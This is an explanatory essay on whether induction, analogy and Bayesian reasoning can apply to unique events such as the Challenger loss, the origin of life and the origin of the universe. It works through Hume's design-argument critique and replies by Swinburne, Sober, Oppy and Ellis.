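# Induction and analogy applied to unique and unrepeated events

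## Why events without precedent are hard to reason about

People learn most of what they know about causes and chances from earlier cases. Doctors expect a drug to work because it worked in other patients. Some events have no earlier cases. The universe began once, as far as anyone knows, life on Earth may have started only once, and some of the disasters that governments plan for have never happened. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether anyone can reason soundly about such events. Scientists and statisticians have joined the argument because they sometimes have to estimate the probability of one.

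Pricing a car insurance policy is easier than reasoning about an event without precedent, because insurers have records of similar drivers. *Insurance Rating Variables* (2019), a guide from the Casualty Actuarial Society and the Insurance Information Institute in the United States, acknowledges that no two drivers are alike. Insurers therefore group drivers who share an age, an accident history or a model year of car, and charge each driver roughly the group's average past cost. The group must be large enough for its record to be reliable. Longley-Cook's 1962 primer, *An Introduction to Credibility Theory*, gave 1,082 claims as a frequent standard, since at that size there is a 90% chance that the number of claims falls within 5% of the number expected. Actuarial students still learn this method, and Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the usual rule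 for smaller groups. Under the 1,082 standard, the record of a group with n claims gets a weight of √(n/1,082), and a broader average gets the rest. With 270 claims the weight is about one half, and with no claims it is zero, so the price depends entirely on the broader average.

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, NASA had flown twenty-four Shuttle missions without losing a vehicle. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Both groups had the same flight record, which contained no losses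 to count.

### The terms, and Bayes' rule

Induction is inferring something unobserved from what people have observed, typically from past cases to further cases. The insurer does this with every policy.

An argument from analogy infers that two things alike in known respects are alike in a further respect. When a new compact car comes on the market and there is almost no data on it, actuaries borrow the figures for a similar vehicle from the same manufacturer, perhaps last year's model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a strong example and a weak one. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. The two drugs also had similar chemical structures. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might dull pain as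 well, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the Sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and thought it "not unreasonable" that they had inhabitants too. Reid had at least as many similarities as Schaumann, but it is hard to see what having a moon has to do with being inhabited, whereas a drug's structure and its effect on mice bear on its effect on people.

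A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone estimates the chance of a new one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), about 275 million Americans were alive on 1 January 2000 and about 2.4 million of them died during the year, so the base rate of death for a randomly chosen American was 0.87%. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, 1.36 million died, a base rate of 8.2%. An American in that age group belongs to both classes and to many others, and the estimate changes nearly tenfold depending on which of the two is used. This dependence on the choice of class is the reference class problem, and Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it is a problem for every major account of what probability is.

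The same figures serve to introduce Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

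posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In 2000, 2.4 million Americans died and 272.6 million survived, so the prior odds that a random American died that year are about 1 to 114. If we learn that the person was over 75, the odds rise, because 57% of those who died were that old, compared with only 5.6% of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives posterior odds of about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.2%. A direct count of people over 75 gives the same probability.

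Every number in that example comes from a count, which is not true of the estimates of the Shuttle's risk. We can treat the engineers' 1 in 100 and the managers' 1 in 100,000 as rival hypotheses and assume, for simplicity, that every flight carried the same independent risk. Twenty-four safe flights then have a probability of about 79% on the engineers' figure and almost 100% on the managers', a likelihood ratio of only 1.27 in the managers' favour. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally probable would end at 56% to 44%, and someone who began with a strong opinion either way would have kept it. Until the twenty-fifth flight, then, conclusions depended almost entirely on the prior. The loss of Challenger on that flight was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers'.

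Insurers face a smaller version of this gap when they launch a new form of insurance. Longley-Cook quotes the actuary Arthur Bailey, who says the underwriters disagree about the price, settle on one anyway, and soon come to think of it as the "right" one. When statistics finally arrive, the underwriters decide only how far to move that price. This works tolerably for insurers because they eventually get statistics.

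### Two problems of induction

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) that induction has no rational foundation even when past cases are plentiful. Bread has nourished people so far, and everyone expects the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what reasoning leads from the first fact to the second. The step seems to need a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume thought there were only two ways to argue for it. One is to show that denying it involves a contradiction, as denying a theorem of geometry does. But a change in the course of nature is conceivable. Hume imagined something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. The other way is to argue from experience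 that nature will be uniform because it has been so far. That argument is itself an induction, so it assumes the principle it is meant to prove.

Hume did not want anyone to stop making inductions, and thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. He held that we make inductions out of habit, not reason. Some later philosophers look for an argument, independent of experience, that the conclusion of a good induction is at least probable. Others deny that a belief needs such an argument to be justified. Henderson reports that a fair number accept that the problem has no solution.

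The general problem of induction, that the unobserved need not resemble the observed, is serious, but it doesn't explain why unprecedented events are especially hard to reason about, because it applies equally to a car insurer's predictions about accidents. Anyone who rejected theories about the origin of life on that ground alone would have to reject the insurer's predictions too.

Unprecedented events pose a special problem for induction, which remains even if we grant that nature is uniform. The simplest inductions have the form "all observed As have been B, so the next A will be B". If nobody has observed an A, it is trivially true both that all observed As were B and that none were, so the pattern supports either conclusion. Uniformity guarantees that regularities continue, but here no regularity has been observed. Hume illustrated this difficulty with Adam, who on first meeting water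 could not have inferred from its being clear and liquid that it would drown him. Later in the same book, Hume went further and claimed that we can infer nothing about the cause of an effect that has no parallel.

Few real cases offer as little experience to draw on as Adam's. A chemist who studies the origin of life has never seen life begin but has seen a great deal of chemistry. Whether an event has a precedent therefore depends on what counts as an earlier case. Every sunrise falls on a date that has never occurred before, but that does not make sunrises mysterious. An event is better called unprecedented when no earlier event fits the description that matters for the question. It is disputed whether any event meets this definition if people are free to redescribe it.

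### Arguing back and arguing forward

Some questions about unprecedented events concern the cause of something that has already happened, such as what chemistry began life or what, if anything, brought about the universe. Others concern whether present conditions will lead to something that has never happened. The first kind requires reasoning from an event back to its cause, and the second from conditions to an outcome. This difference has little to do with dates. "How probable was it that life would start on the early Earth?" is about the distant past, but it is more like a forecast because answering it means reasoning from conditions to an outcome.

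Reasoning from an effect back to its cause has the advantage that the effect can be examined. In Hume's example, a traveller finds a watch on a desert island and concludes that people have been there. Archaeologists reason in much the same way. Potters of the ancient Moche culture in Peru left marks on the necks of their pots. Potters in Peru today use such marks to tell whose pot is whose when they share a kiln, so the old marks probably showed ownership as well. In Bayesian terms, the reasoner compares several possible causes, each with its prior, and asks how probable each one makes the effect. *Bayes' rule*, on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, gives the example of a murder with two suspects, in which Professor Plum is at first twice as likely to be guilty as Miss Scarlet. A clue four times as probable if Scarlet did it would make her twice as likely to be guilty as Plum. The calculation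 works even though the murder happened only once, but the figure of four has to come from what the detective knows about other people and other crimes.

Someone predicting an unprecedented event has no effects of it to examine yet. The forecast will eventually be tested, though for a first-of-its-kind disaster that may mean waiting for the disaster to happen. A theory of how the universe began, by contrast, has to rely on whatever traces are left.

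Hume's *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State*, a dialogue about inferring God from the order of nature, examines when we can reason from an event back to its cause and then from that cause to something new. One speaker points out that anybody who sees a half-finished building surrounded by bricks and mortar infers that builders were at work and will finish it. The friend accepts this inference, but only because we know people from countless other cases. Similarly, a single print in the sand shows, taken alone, only that something of that shape pressed there. We can infer a second footprint, since washed away, because we know that humans have two feet. When we know a cause only through a single effect, the friend argues, we cannot use it to infer anything further. If a scale lifts a ten-ounce body, we can conclude that the weight on the other side exceeds ten ounces, but not that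 it exceeds a hundred.

This rule looks too strict for science. A physicist who explains one strange reading by a new particle will, and should, use the same hypothesis to predict other readings. But the prediction relies on a great deal of physics that other experiments established, so the example is a weaker objection to Hume's speaker than it first appears.

### Three grades of novelty

Events that people call unique differ a good deal in how much is missing.

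Some events are unique only in their details. The next United States presidential election will have a combination of candidates and economic conditions that has never occurred, but there have been many presidential elections before it. Strictly speaking, it is not unprecedented, just as the next driver an insurer covers is not. The hard part is deciding which past cases to compare it with.

Some events are the first of their kind but have a known mechanism, meaning a process that would produce the event and is described well enough to predict what it would do in new conditions. Nobody in recorded history has seen an asteroid a kilometre wide hit the Earth. Astronomers can still work out such an asteroid's orbit, and its energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, as it is for a pebble. A rocky asteroid of that size moving at 20 kilometres a second would have the energy of about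 75 billion tons of TNT. Hume had no objection to inferences of this kind. He observed that mathematics lets an engineer apply the laws of motion to any machine, while the laws themselves come from experience alone. The inference about the asteroid therefore still relies on past cases, but they are cases of moving bodies in general, not of asteroid strikes. Sometimes only part of the mechanism is well understood. Simple physics gives the energy of the impact, but the effect of the dust on harvests several years later is much less certain.

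The hardest events to reason about are the first of their kind and have a disputed mechanism. The start of life is the standard example, since chemists have proposed several routes from non-living matter to the first cells but have not agreed on any. The Shuttle before 1986 falls somewhere between the start of life and the asteroid in difficulty, because engineers understood most of its parts well but disagreed with managers about how often the whole would fail.

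When the mechanism behind an event is disputed, the chance of the event is an average over the rival accounts, each weighted by the probability that it is right. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10 under one account and 1 in a million under another. Someone who finds the two accounts equally credible should estimate about 5%, while someone who gives the first account only a 1% chance of being right should estimate about 0.1%. The estimates differ fifty-fold solely because of the weight given to the first account, and there is no earlier case of the event to show which weight is right.

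## Hume's case that a singular effect tells us nothing about its cause

Anyone who weighs rival accounts of how the universe or life began assumes that experience gives some reason to prefer one account to another. Hume doubted that it could do so for an effect with no parallel. He raised the doubt at the end of *Of a Particular Providence*, the dialogue with the half-finished building and the footprint. He developed a related argument at more length in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death, in which three friends argue about what people can know of God.

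Cleanthes defends the argument from design. He describes the world as one great machine made up of smaller machines, whose parts suit their purposes as the parts of human products do. He argues that similar effects have similar causes, so the maker of the world must be something like a human mind, though far more powerful. The sceptic Philo, whom most readers take to be closest to Hume, attacks this argument. Demea, the third speaker, thinks God's nature is beyond human understanding.

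### From falling stones to the universe

Philo starts by arguing that evidence weakens as the new case becomes less like the old ones. We have seen stones fall thousands of times, so we confidently expect the next one to fall. Once we know that blood circulates in human beings, we do not doubt that it circulates in Titius and Maevius, stock Roman names for any two people. If we had seen blood circulate only in frogs and fishes, we would have a strong presumption, but not certainty, that it circulates in humans. The inference from blood circulating in animals to sap circulating in plants is much weaker, and Philo remarks that better experiments proved the people who hastily drew it wrong.

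We infer with the greatest certainty that a house had a builder, because we know from experience that builders make houses. But Philo argues that the universe is so unlike a house that Cleanthes can offer at most "a guess, a conjecture, a presumption" that its cause was similar.

In these examples, how closely the new case resembles the old ones matters more than the number of past observations. Seeing blood circulate in a million more animals would not have made the inference about sap much stronger. Hume does not explain how to measure resemblance, and counting shared features would not be enough. Plants and animals have a great deal in common, but the difference that matters for this question is that plants have nothing like a heart.

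The examples also support only a modest conclusion. Philo holds that the evidence weakens in proportion to the unlikeness, and none of his examples reduces it to zero. In the *Enquiry*, where the footprint example appears, Hume wrote that an imperfect analogy still "has some force", depending on the degree of resemblance. Hume needs a further argument to conclude that we can infer nothing at all.

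Cleanthes tries to move the universe up the scale. The steps of a stair are plainly there for human legs to climb, and human legs are there for walking. He admits that the inference about legs is the less certain of the two, but insists that it is better than a guess. Philo replies that the step from houses to the universe is longer than Cleanthes thinks, for several reasons:

- A change in size, position, age or even the surrounding air can have unexpected effects, so careful people run new experiments before they apply an old result to new circumstances.
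- Cleanthes reasons from a small part to the whole. We cannot learn how a man comes into being by watching a hair grow.
- Thought is only one of many causes at work in the world, along with heat, cold, attraction and repulsion. Philo sees no reason to make it the model for everything else.
- Cleanthes reasons from a finished world to one that was still forming, although knowing how an adult animal feeds itself tells us little about how a foetus grows.

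The last of these is a problem for scientists as much as for theologians. Anyone who explains how the universe began has to apply what people observe now to conditions that nobody has observed. Philo thinks nature shows new principles whenever its situation changes, and that it would be rash to claim to know which ones operated when a universe was forming.

### What a footprint can prove

In *Of a Particular Providence*, the narrator raises the building and the footprint as an objection, asking why we shouldn't also treat the present world as an unfinished building and expect its maker to complete it in some other place or time.

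The friend answers that we can infer the finished house or the missing second print only because we already know people from what Hume calls "a hundred other experiences and observations". Someone who knew of human beings only through one half-built house could not tell whether they ever finished their houses.

The first step, from the print to a thing of that shape, also needs past experience, though the friend seems to treat it as needing none. We think something pressed the hollow into the sand because we have seen other objects leave marks in soft surfaces. Somebody who had never seen this happen would have no reason to connect the hollow with a foot-shaped object.

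The friend argues that God, unlike the builders, is a single being who belongs to no species or genus, so there are no similar beings whose behaviour we could consult. We can credit God only with the power and goodness that the world displays. Similarly, nobody could tell just from a picture by the Greek painter Zeuxis that he was also a sculptor.

In a note, Hume defends this rule as a general maxim about any cause that we know only by its effects. Such a cause would need different, greater or more widely acting qualities to produce a new effect, and the old effect gives no evidence of them. He says it is also arbitrary to suppose that the cause simply carries on as before, because the known effect shows no trace of what its cause does at other times and places.

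Swinburne (1968), in *The Argument from Design*, objected that adopting the maxim everywhere "would lead to the abandonment of science", since a scientist who said only that the cause of an event had the power to produce it would have told us nothing. Beaudoin, in *On Some Criticisms of Hume's Principle of Proportioning Cause to Effect*, develops the objection with a planet that accelerates an asteroid three miles wide. On the strictest reading of the maxim, we could say only that the planet was able to accelerate an asteroid of that size in that region on that day. We could not predict its effect on a smaller asteroid, or on the same one a week later.

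Beaudoin would let us credit a cause with whatever an adequate explanation of its known effects requires. An adequate explanation should normally describe a mechanism and extend to other cases, so we may say that the Earth can accelerate anything with mass. Beaudoin admits that this departs from Hume's own, stricter use of the maxim. The approach works well for the Earth partly because people have watched it accelerate many things. When we know a cause through only one effect, we have less evidence, though usually some. For example, a single explosion leaves a crater, scattered fragments and burns, and an investigator who infers a cause from the crater can check it against the burns.

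### The argument in steps

The narrator ends the dialogue by going further than the friend. The friend had assumed throughout that we could know a cause purely from its effect, and had asked only what else we could infer from the cause. The narrator doubts that we could get even that far. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. We can infer one thing from another only if we have found things of those two kinds constantly conjoined, meaning that they have always gone together in our experience.
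2. An entirely singular effect belongs to no kind that we know.
3. So we have never found things of its kind conjoined with any kind of cause.
4. So we can infer nothing about its cause.

The first premise comes from Hume's general account of causation in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*. He held that when one kind of event has always accompanied another, we predict one on seeing the other, and call them cause and effect. He thought no single instance shows us the connection between them, and we get the idea of a connection only from repetition. He called it an "unpardonable temerity" to judge the whole course of nature from one experiment, though elsewhere he allowed that one careful experiment can identify a cause.

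The conclusion follows if we accept the two premises. Philo applies the same reasoning to the universe. He argues that to show an orderly universe must come from a mind like ours, we would need "experience of the origin of worlds", and that having seen people build ships and cities is not enough.

Hume states the argument cautiously in both places. The narrator writes only that he does not see how we could form any conjecture about such a cause, and he does not "insist" on the difficulty. Philo says that the inference "may be difficult to explain". Both passages therefore read more like a challenge to show how such an inference could work than a proof that it could not.

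The first premise is also hard to reconcile with Hume's example of the frogs and fishes. Hume grants that someone who has seen blood circulate only in frogs and fishes has a strong presumption that it also circulates in humans. This inference satisfies the premise only if we put humans, frogs and fishes into one broad kind, animals. The narrator soon restates the premise more loosely, requiring only that the cause and the effect resemble other causes and effects that we know. This rule is more plausible, but it makes the second premise harder to satisfy, because an effect now counts as entirely singular only if it resembles nothing we know in any respect that matters.

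### "Other earths"

Cleanthes notices that Philo's argument also threatens astronomy. Copernicus held that the Earth moves round the Sun, but nobody had watched an earth do so. A quibbler could therefore ask him "Have you other earths?", just as Philo asks about other universes.

Philo interrupts to answer that we have seen other earths move. The Moon is another earth, which we see turning, and so is Venus. The Sun also rotates, the planets are all earths, and moons circle Jupiter and Saturn and travel with them round the Sun. He claims that such resemblances are the only proofs of Copernicus's system, and asks Cleanthes to produce similar ones for the origin of the universe.

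According to Philo, the medieval schools taught that the heavenly bodies consist of a special substance that cannot change or decay, which made the Earth unlike anything in the sky. Galileo began by attacking this distinction. He showed that the Moon, like the Earth, is round, dense, uneven on its surface, and dark where the Sun does not light it. Similar findings about the planets followed, and after that, Philo says, astronomers could apply to one body what they had learned from another.

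Philo counts Venus and Jupiter as "other earths" because they resemble the Earth in the respects that matter for the question of motion, though they differ from it in size, distance from the Sun and much else. The Earth had seemed to be in a class of its own until astronomers found a description that put it in a larger class. Philo thereby concedes that an event can lack an exact precedent and still resemble earlier cases closely enough for us to reason about it. He also concedes that people can be wrong about whether a thing has a parallel, and that research can correct them.

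The concession does not win the argument for Cleanthes. Astronomers had seen other planets move, so they had observed the feature they wanted to attribute to the Earth. But nobody, Philo argues, has seen anything similar to a universe come into being. He asks Cleanthes, "Have worlds ever been formed under your eye?"

Hume is wrong, however, that resemblance was the only evidence for Copernicus. In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley discovered that the stars appear to shift slightly over the course of a year, and he explained the shift by the Earth's motion and the speed of light. His inference relied on general knowledge about light and motion, not on having seen other planets move. Hume could reply that this general knowledge also came from past cases, but those cases did not involve other earths.

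Cleanthes makes a different reply at the start of the next conversation, saying that the resemblance between nature and human products is too obvious to need proof. He imagines a voice in the clouds, far louder than any human voice, that speaks to every nation at the same moment in its own language and gives wise advice. Nobody would hesitate to attribute it to an intelligent speaker, although it would be as far outside our experience as Philo's objection requires. He also imagines books that grow and reproduce like plants. Anyone who opened one and found an argument in it would still conclude that the first book came from a mind.

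According to the young man who narrates the *Dialogues*, Philo was "a little embarrassed and confounded" by Cleanthes's example of the voice. It is a good example because it shows that we can learn about the cause of an effect even when the effect is unprecedented in scale. But the voice speaks sensibly in known languages, and we have a great deal of experience of where sentences come from, so it is not entirely singular in Hume's sense. To use it against Philo, Cleanthes has to show that the order in nature is as much like human work as the voice is like human speech, and he simply asserts that the likeness is greater.

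### What the argument covers

Hume aimed his argument at theology, but Temple (1992) notes in *Hume's Logical Objection to the Argument From Design* that it applies equally to any theory of how the universe began, including a purely materialist one. Hume was aware of this. The friend in the *Enquiry* says that the rule about proportioning a cause to its effect holds whether the cause is "brute unconscious matter" or a mind.

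Philo makes the same point by inventing rivals to the design theory. He suggests that the world looks more like a plant or an animal than a watch, so perhaps it grew from a seed, and comets are the seeds of new worlds. He adds that spiders on a planet of their own would find it natural to think a spider had spun the universe. When Demea asks what data he has, Philo answers that there are "no data to establish any system of cosmogony", that is, any theory of how the universe began. He means that Cleanthes's design theory has no better support than these rivals.

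Philo also offers a materialist theory, adapted from the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus. In this theory, a finite number of particles, moving for ever, will sooner or later fall into every possible arrangement. A stable arrangement will last once it arises, and its parts will look as though someone had fitted them together. Cleanthes objects that animals have many things they do not need to survive, such as a second eye. Philo accepts that the theory is incomplete but thinks every other theory of the kind has comparable faults, and he recommends "a total suspense of judgement". Temple adds that Philo seems to allow the design theory a slight advantage near the end of the book, and scholars disagree about how seriously to take this.

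Shortly before recommending that we suspend judgement, Philo puts the odds at "a thousand, a million to one" against any of the theories on offer being true. These conclusions differ, because someone who gives each of a thousand rival theories a small probability has not suspended judgement, and can still raise the probability of one if evidence favours it. The abundance of weak analogies supports the long odds, but only the argument from singularity, if it works, supports having no opinion at all.

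Modern physics looks like a counter-example, since cosmologists draw detailed conclusions about the Big Bang, which happened only once. Millican's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the *Enquiry* describes an answer from the philosopher J. C. A. Gaskin. Physicists infer the Big Bang by extrapolating from known regularities, so Gaskin calls it an "internal" cause. God would be an "external" cause, entirely different from any known thing, and no regularity leads to it. This fairly defends Hume's objection to inferring God, but it makes him more lenient than Philo, who thought it rash to say what principles operate when a universe forms. It also implies that the Big Bang is not entirely singular.

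Hume's argument depends heavily on the universe being singular and unparalleled, but he gives no argument in the *Enquiry* that it is. The narrator attributes the idea to Epicurus's opponents, who he says "always suppose" it, and says the friend's reasoning deserves attention on that supposition. A theist or a physicist could reject the supposition, and critics such as Swinburne and Elliott Sober have rejected Hume's argument.

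The start of life falls well short of the condition. Chemists can run laboratory reactions under conditions they think resemble those of the early Earth, and by Hume's own standard such an experiment has some force as evidence. The inference from it might be as good as the one from frogs to humans or as poor as the one from blood to sap, depending on how closely the experiment matches the early Earth in the respects that matter.

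## The reply that nothing is unique under every description

In the *Dialogues*, Philo challenges Cleanthes to explain how we could infer the cause of something "single, individual, without parallel". Swinburne thought that Philo had treated two objections as one. The first is that we can infer an unobserved cause only if we have observed other causes of the same kind. The second is that we can conclude nothing about an object that is the only one of its kind. Someone could accept either objection and reject the other, so Swinburne answered them separately.

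### Causes that nobody has observed

If we could infer only causes of a kind we had already observed, nobody could infer a god from the order in nature without having watched other gods produce order. But the same rule would also exclude a good deal of physics. Swinburne's example is the theory that gases consist of molecules. Billiard balls flying about in a box would press on its walls by bouncing off them. Physicists had no better explanation of the pressure a gas exerts on its container, so they concluded that gases consist of particles that resemble billiard balls except in size and some other respects. Nobody had observed a molecule at the time.

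Swinburne describes the general pattern as follows. Suppose that things of one kind, A, have causes of kind B, and we find things of another kind, A*, that resemble A. If we have no more satisfactory explanation of the A*s, we may conclude that they have causes of a new kind, B*. We should suppose that B* resembles B except where the differences between A and A* force us to suppose otherwise.

Molecules are a clear counterexample to Hume's strict premise, but not to his looser version, which requires only a resemblance to known causes and effects. Physicists could compare molecules to billiard balls, whose behavior they already knew. So we can infer causes of a new kind if they are similar enough to known ones.

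Swinburne gives the aether as an example of an analogy that failed. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that waves on a pond travel in water and sound waves in air, so they concluded that light waves must also travel in something, which they called the aether. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, like a shaken rope, and such waves pass through the interior of a solid but not of a liquid or a gas. The aether therefore had to be an extremely stiff solid, yet the planets moved through it without slowing down. Each difference between light and ordinary waves forced physicists to give the aether another property that no known solid had, and Swinburne says they eventually concluded that the argument for it was very weak.

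Swinburne holds that an analogy gives more support when the similarities are close, and also when the resulting theory makes explanations simpler and more coherent. Physicists had arrived at both molecules and the aether through familiar analogies, and they also needed experiments to learn which idea to keep. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell calculated that if a gas consists of colliding particles, its viscosity, or resistance to flow, should not depend on its density. This surprised him, but experiments he published in 1866 confirmed it over a wide range of pressures. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect that the Earth's motion through the aether should have had on the speed of light, and found none.

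Swinburne defends a version of the design argument. He starts from the fact that objects obey simple laws of nature nearly all the time. People produce a few regularities of this kind, as when a singer sings a tune or a dancer keeps time with the music, and he argues that an agent produces the rest. This agent would be intelligent and make choices, as people do, but would need immense power. It could not have a body, because an agent with a body controls the rest of the world only through that body, and so relies on laws that the hypothesis would leave unexplained. Swinburne also thinks the hypothesis makes our picture of the world simpler, because one kind of explanation, the choice of an agent, would replace two. He admits that the argument depends on the strength of the analogy, and leaves assessing it to "the preacher and the poet".

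Gary Doore (1980), in a reply to Swinburne, remarks that songs and dances start and stop, whereas the laws of nature operate constantly. The proposed agent would also differ from every agent we know in its power and in having no body. These are large differences, and Swinburne himself says such differences weaken an analogy, as they did with the aether. He shows that this type of inference is legitimate, but not that this particular inference is strong.

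### Unique under which description?

People sometimes put the objection that we can learn nothing about a one-of-a-kind object in terms of reference classes. An essay on the website of Internet Infidels, which promotes secular views, reports the claim that the universe is unique and so belongs to no reference class. On this view, nobody can say that the universe is more probable on one hypothesis than on another, and its existence cannot be evidence for anything.

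Swinburne replies that cosmologists reach well-tested conclusions about the universe, and physical anthropologists about the origin of the human race, although we know of only one universe and one human race. He also argues that uniqueness depends on how we describe a thing. "Nothing describable is unique under all descriptions", he writes, since even the universe is, like the solar system, a number of material bodies spread through empty space. Equally, everything is unique under some description. Temple notes that Thomas McPherson made the same point in a 1972 book.

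Anthropology is a weaker example than it looks, even though there is only one human race. Anthropologists know a great deal about how other species arose and how children inherit features from their parents, and they have the fossils of many related species. Their conclusions rest on many past cases that fall under a broader description than "human race". A follower of Hume can accept these conclusions, because Hume objected only to inferring the cause of an effect that resembles nothing we know.

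If any two things share some description, then sharing one cannot justify carrying a conclusion from one to the other. Swinburne's description of the universe, a number of material bodies spread through empty space, fits the solar system, which formed when a cloud of gas and dust collapsed under its own gravity. It also fits the communications satellites that people have built and launched into orbit around the Earth. If that description were enough, we could infer from the solar system that the universe began as a collapsing cloud, and from the satellites that engineers made it. We can infer neither, and Swinburne, who says he has no space to analyse the matter in detail, does not explain which descriptions do support an inference.

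He was only trying to refute a principle. Being the only universe does not make ours singular in the way Hume's argument requires. A sceptic has to argue that nothing the universe has in common with other things would let us infer how it began. Someone who thinks we can reason about its origin has to find a description that the universe shares with things of known origin, and give some reason to think that the origin depends on the features in that description. Philo did this for the motion of the planets.

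### Comparing hypotheses without a sample of universes

In *Philosophy of Biology* (1993), the American philosopher Elliott Sober defended the design argument against Hume without relying on resemblance. On Sober's reading, Hume treats the argument as an induction from a sample, which is empty because nobody has watched other universes being made. Sober thinks a better version needs no sample and relies only on the likelihood ratio, so that the evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable.

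A dice example shows why this can work for a single case. Suppose someone makes a twelve-sided die of an entirely new design, throws it once and then destroys it. One hypothesis is that the die was fair, and another is that the maker weighted it to land on 7 half the time. If it lands on 7, that result is six times as probable on the second hypothesis as on the first. We can calculate this without having seen another die of the same design, because each hypothesis specifies the probability of a 7.

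In the same way, a defender of design can say that the intricate structure of an eye is much more probable if a designer made it than if random physical processes did. In *Hume and the Argument for Biological Design*, Oppy quotes Sober, who is not surprised that intelligent people favoured design when the only alternative was random processes. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection later provided a much better alternative. Oppy thinks that Hume already had serious alternatives. The Newtonian cosmology of the time held that the universe contained infinitely many stars, and among infinitely many worlds some would by chance look designed.

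Oppy also describes an event that happens only once. In a distant galaxy, a hundred billion billion people each roll a fair hundred-sided die, and all of them get 17. Oppy argues that once the people have carefully checked for cheating and found none, they should conclude that the result was a fluke. A comparison of likelihoods suggests the opposite. With fair dice, the probability of this result is 1 divided by a number with 200 billion billion zeros. Even someone who thought the chance of undetected cheating was one in a trillion should therefore be almost certain that somebody had cheated. The people in the galaxy can reasonably reach this conclusion because they know from other occasions that people sometimes rig dice, and that a rigged set might well show the same number.

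Sober came to think that defenders of the design argument lack this kind of background knowledge. In later essays he objects that nobody can say how probable an eye is on the design hypothesis without knowing what the designer wanted and was able to do. A designer who wanted animals to live in darkness, for example, would not give them eyes. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the panda's clumsy "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone, is evidence against a designer, since a sensible one would have made something better. Sober replied that Gould was also assuming knowledge of what a designer would want.

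A defender of design could add to the hypothesis that the designer wanted eyes exactly like those we see. The evidence would then be certain if the hypothesis were true. But anyone can do this for any hypothesis. Sober gives the example of explaining a rumbling in the attic by supposing that gremlins are bowling there. If they were, we would expect a rumbling, yet hardly anyone would take the suggestion seriously. This is partly because the gremlin hypothesis is very improbable to begin with, but Sober also insists that we need evidence for the designer's aims that is independent of the eye itself.

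We have that evidence for a watch or a half-finished building because, as Hume's friend says in the *Enquiry*, we have experience of people. Sober's version of the design argument therefore does not need the sample of universes that Hume demanded, but it still needs some experience of the cause.

The evidence for design looks far stronger in an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which the words "MADE BY GOD" turn up all over the Earth, in the crystal pattern of granite and on the skins of animals. Oppy is not convinced even by this, because we have no independent evidence that a designer of the world would use English. That seems too sceptical. We know a great deal about where English sentences come from, and a writer who knew English would explain the words in the granite far better than geology would. But all of this experience is of human writers, so we would suspect pranksters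 well before a god.

Sober asks for experience that is easier to get than the experience Philo asks for, because it need not be of universes beginning. This makes a large difference to physical theories. According to the Big Bang theory, nuclear reactions in the first few minutes turned about a quarter of ordinary matter, by mass, into helium. Physicists calculated this proportion partly from reactions they had studied in laboratories, and astronomers find close to the same proportion in gas that stars have hardly altered. Physicists can therefore show that the evidence is very probable on the theory without observing another universe, but they cannot calculate a comparable figure from the hypothesis of a designer with unknown aims.

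### Learning the laws of a single universe

The South African cosmologist George Ellis accepts the evidence for a hot Big Bang but argues that the uniqueness of the universe still restricts what anyone can learn about it. Ellis (2008), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, begins with four theses:

- Nobody can experiment on the universe, because we cannot run it again with different starting conditions.
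- Nobody can compare the universe with other universes.
- The idea of a law of physics that applies to only one object is questionable. A law describes how a set of things behaves although their starting conditions differ, and one object cannot show which of its features are lawful and which are accidents.
- Probability is a problematic idea when only one object exists. To call some feature of the universe improbable is to assume that it could have been otherwise, and that each alternative had a definite chance.

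Cosmologists are not the only scientists who study events they cannot reproduce by experiment. Nobody can rerun the formation of Antarctica or supernova 1987A, but we can compare them with other continents and other exploding stars. Ellis therefore suggests that the study of an event is part of cosmology if the event has happened only once in the entire universe. If it has happened in many places, it belongs to a class, even if we cannot see the other members. Under this test, whether the study of the origin of life is part of cosmology depends on whether life exists elsewhere.

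Ellis grants that we can treat each region of space as a "mini-universe" and use it to test the laws that operate locally. Astronomers can also compare regions to check that matter is spread evenly on the largest scales. Ellis thinks this does not explain why. The explanation would have to come from the starting conditions of the whole universe, or from some law about the whole, and there is only one universe to observe.

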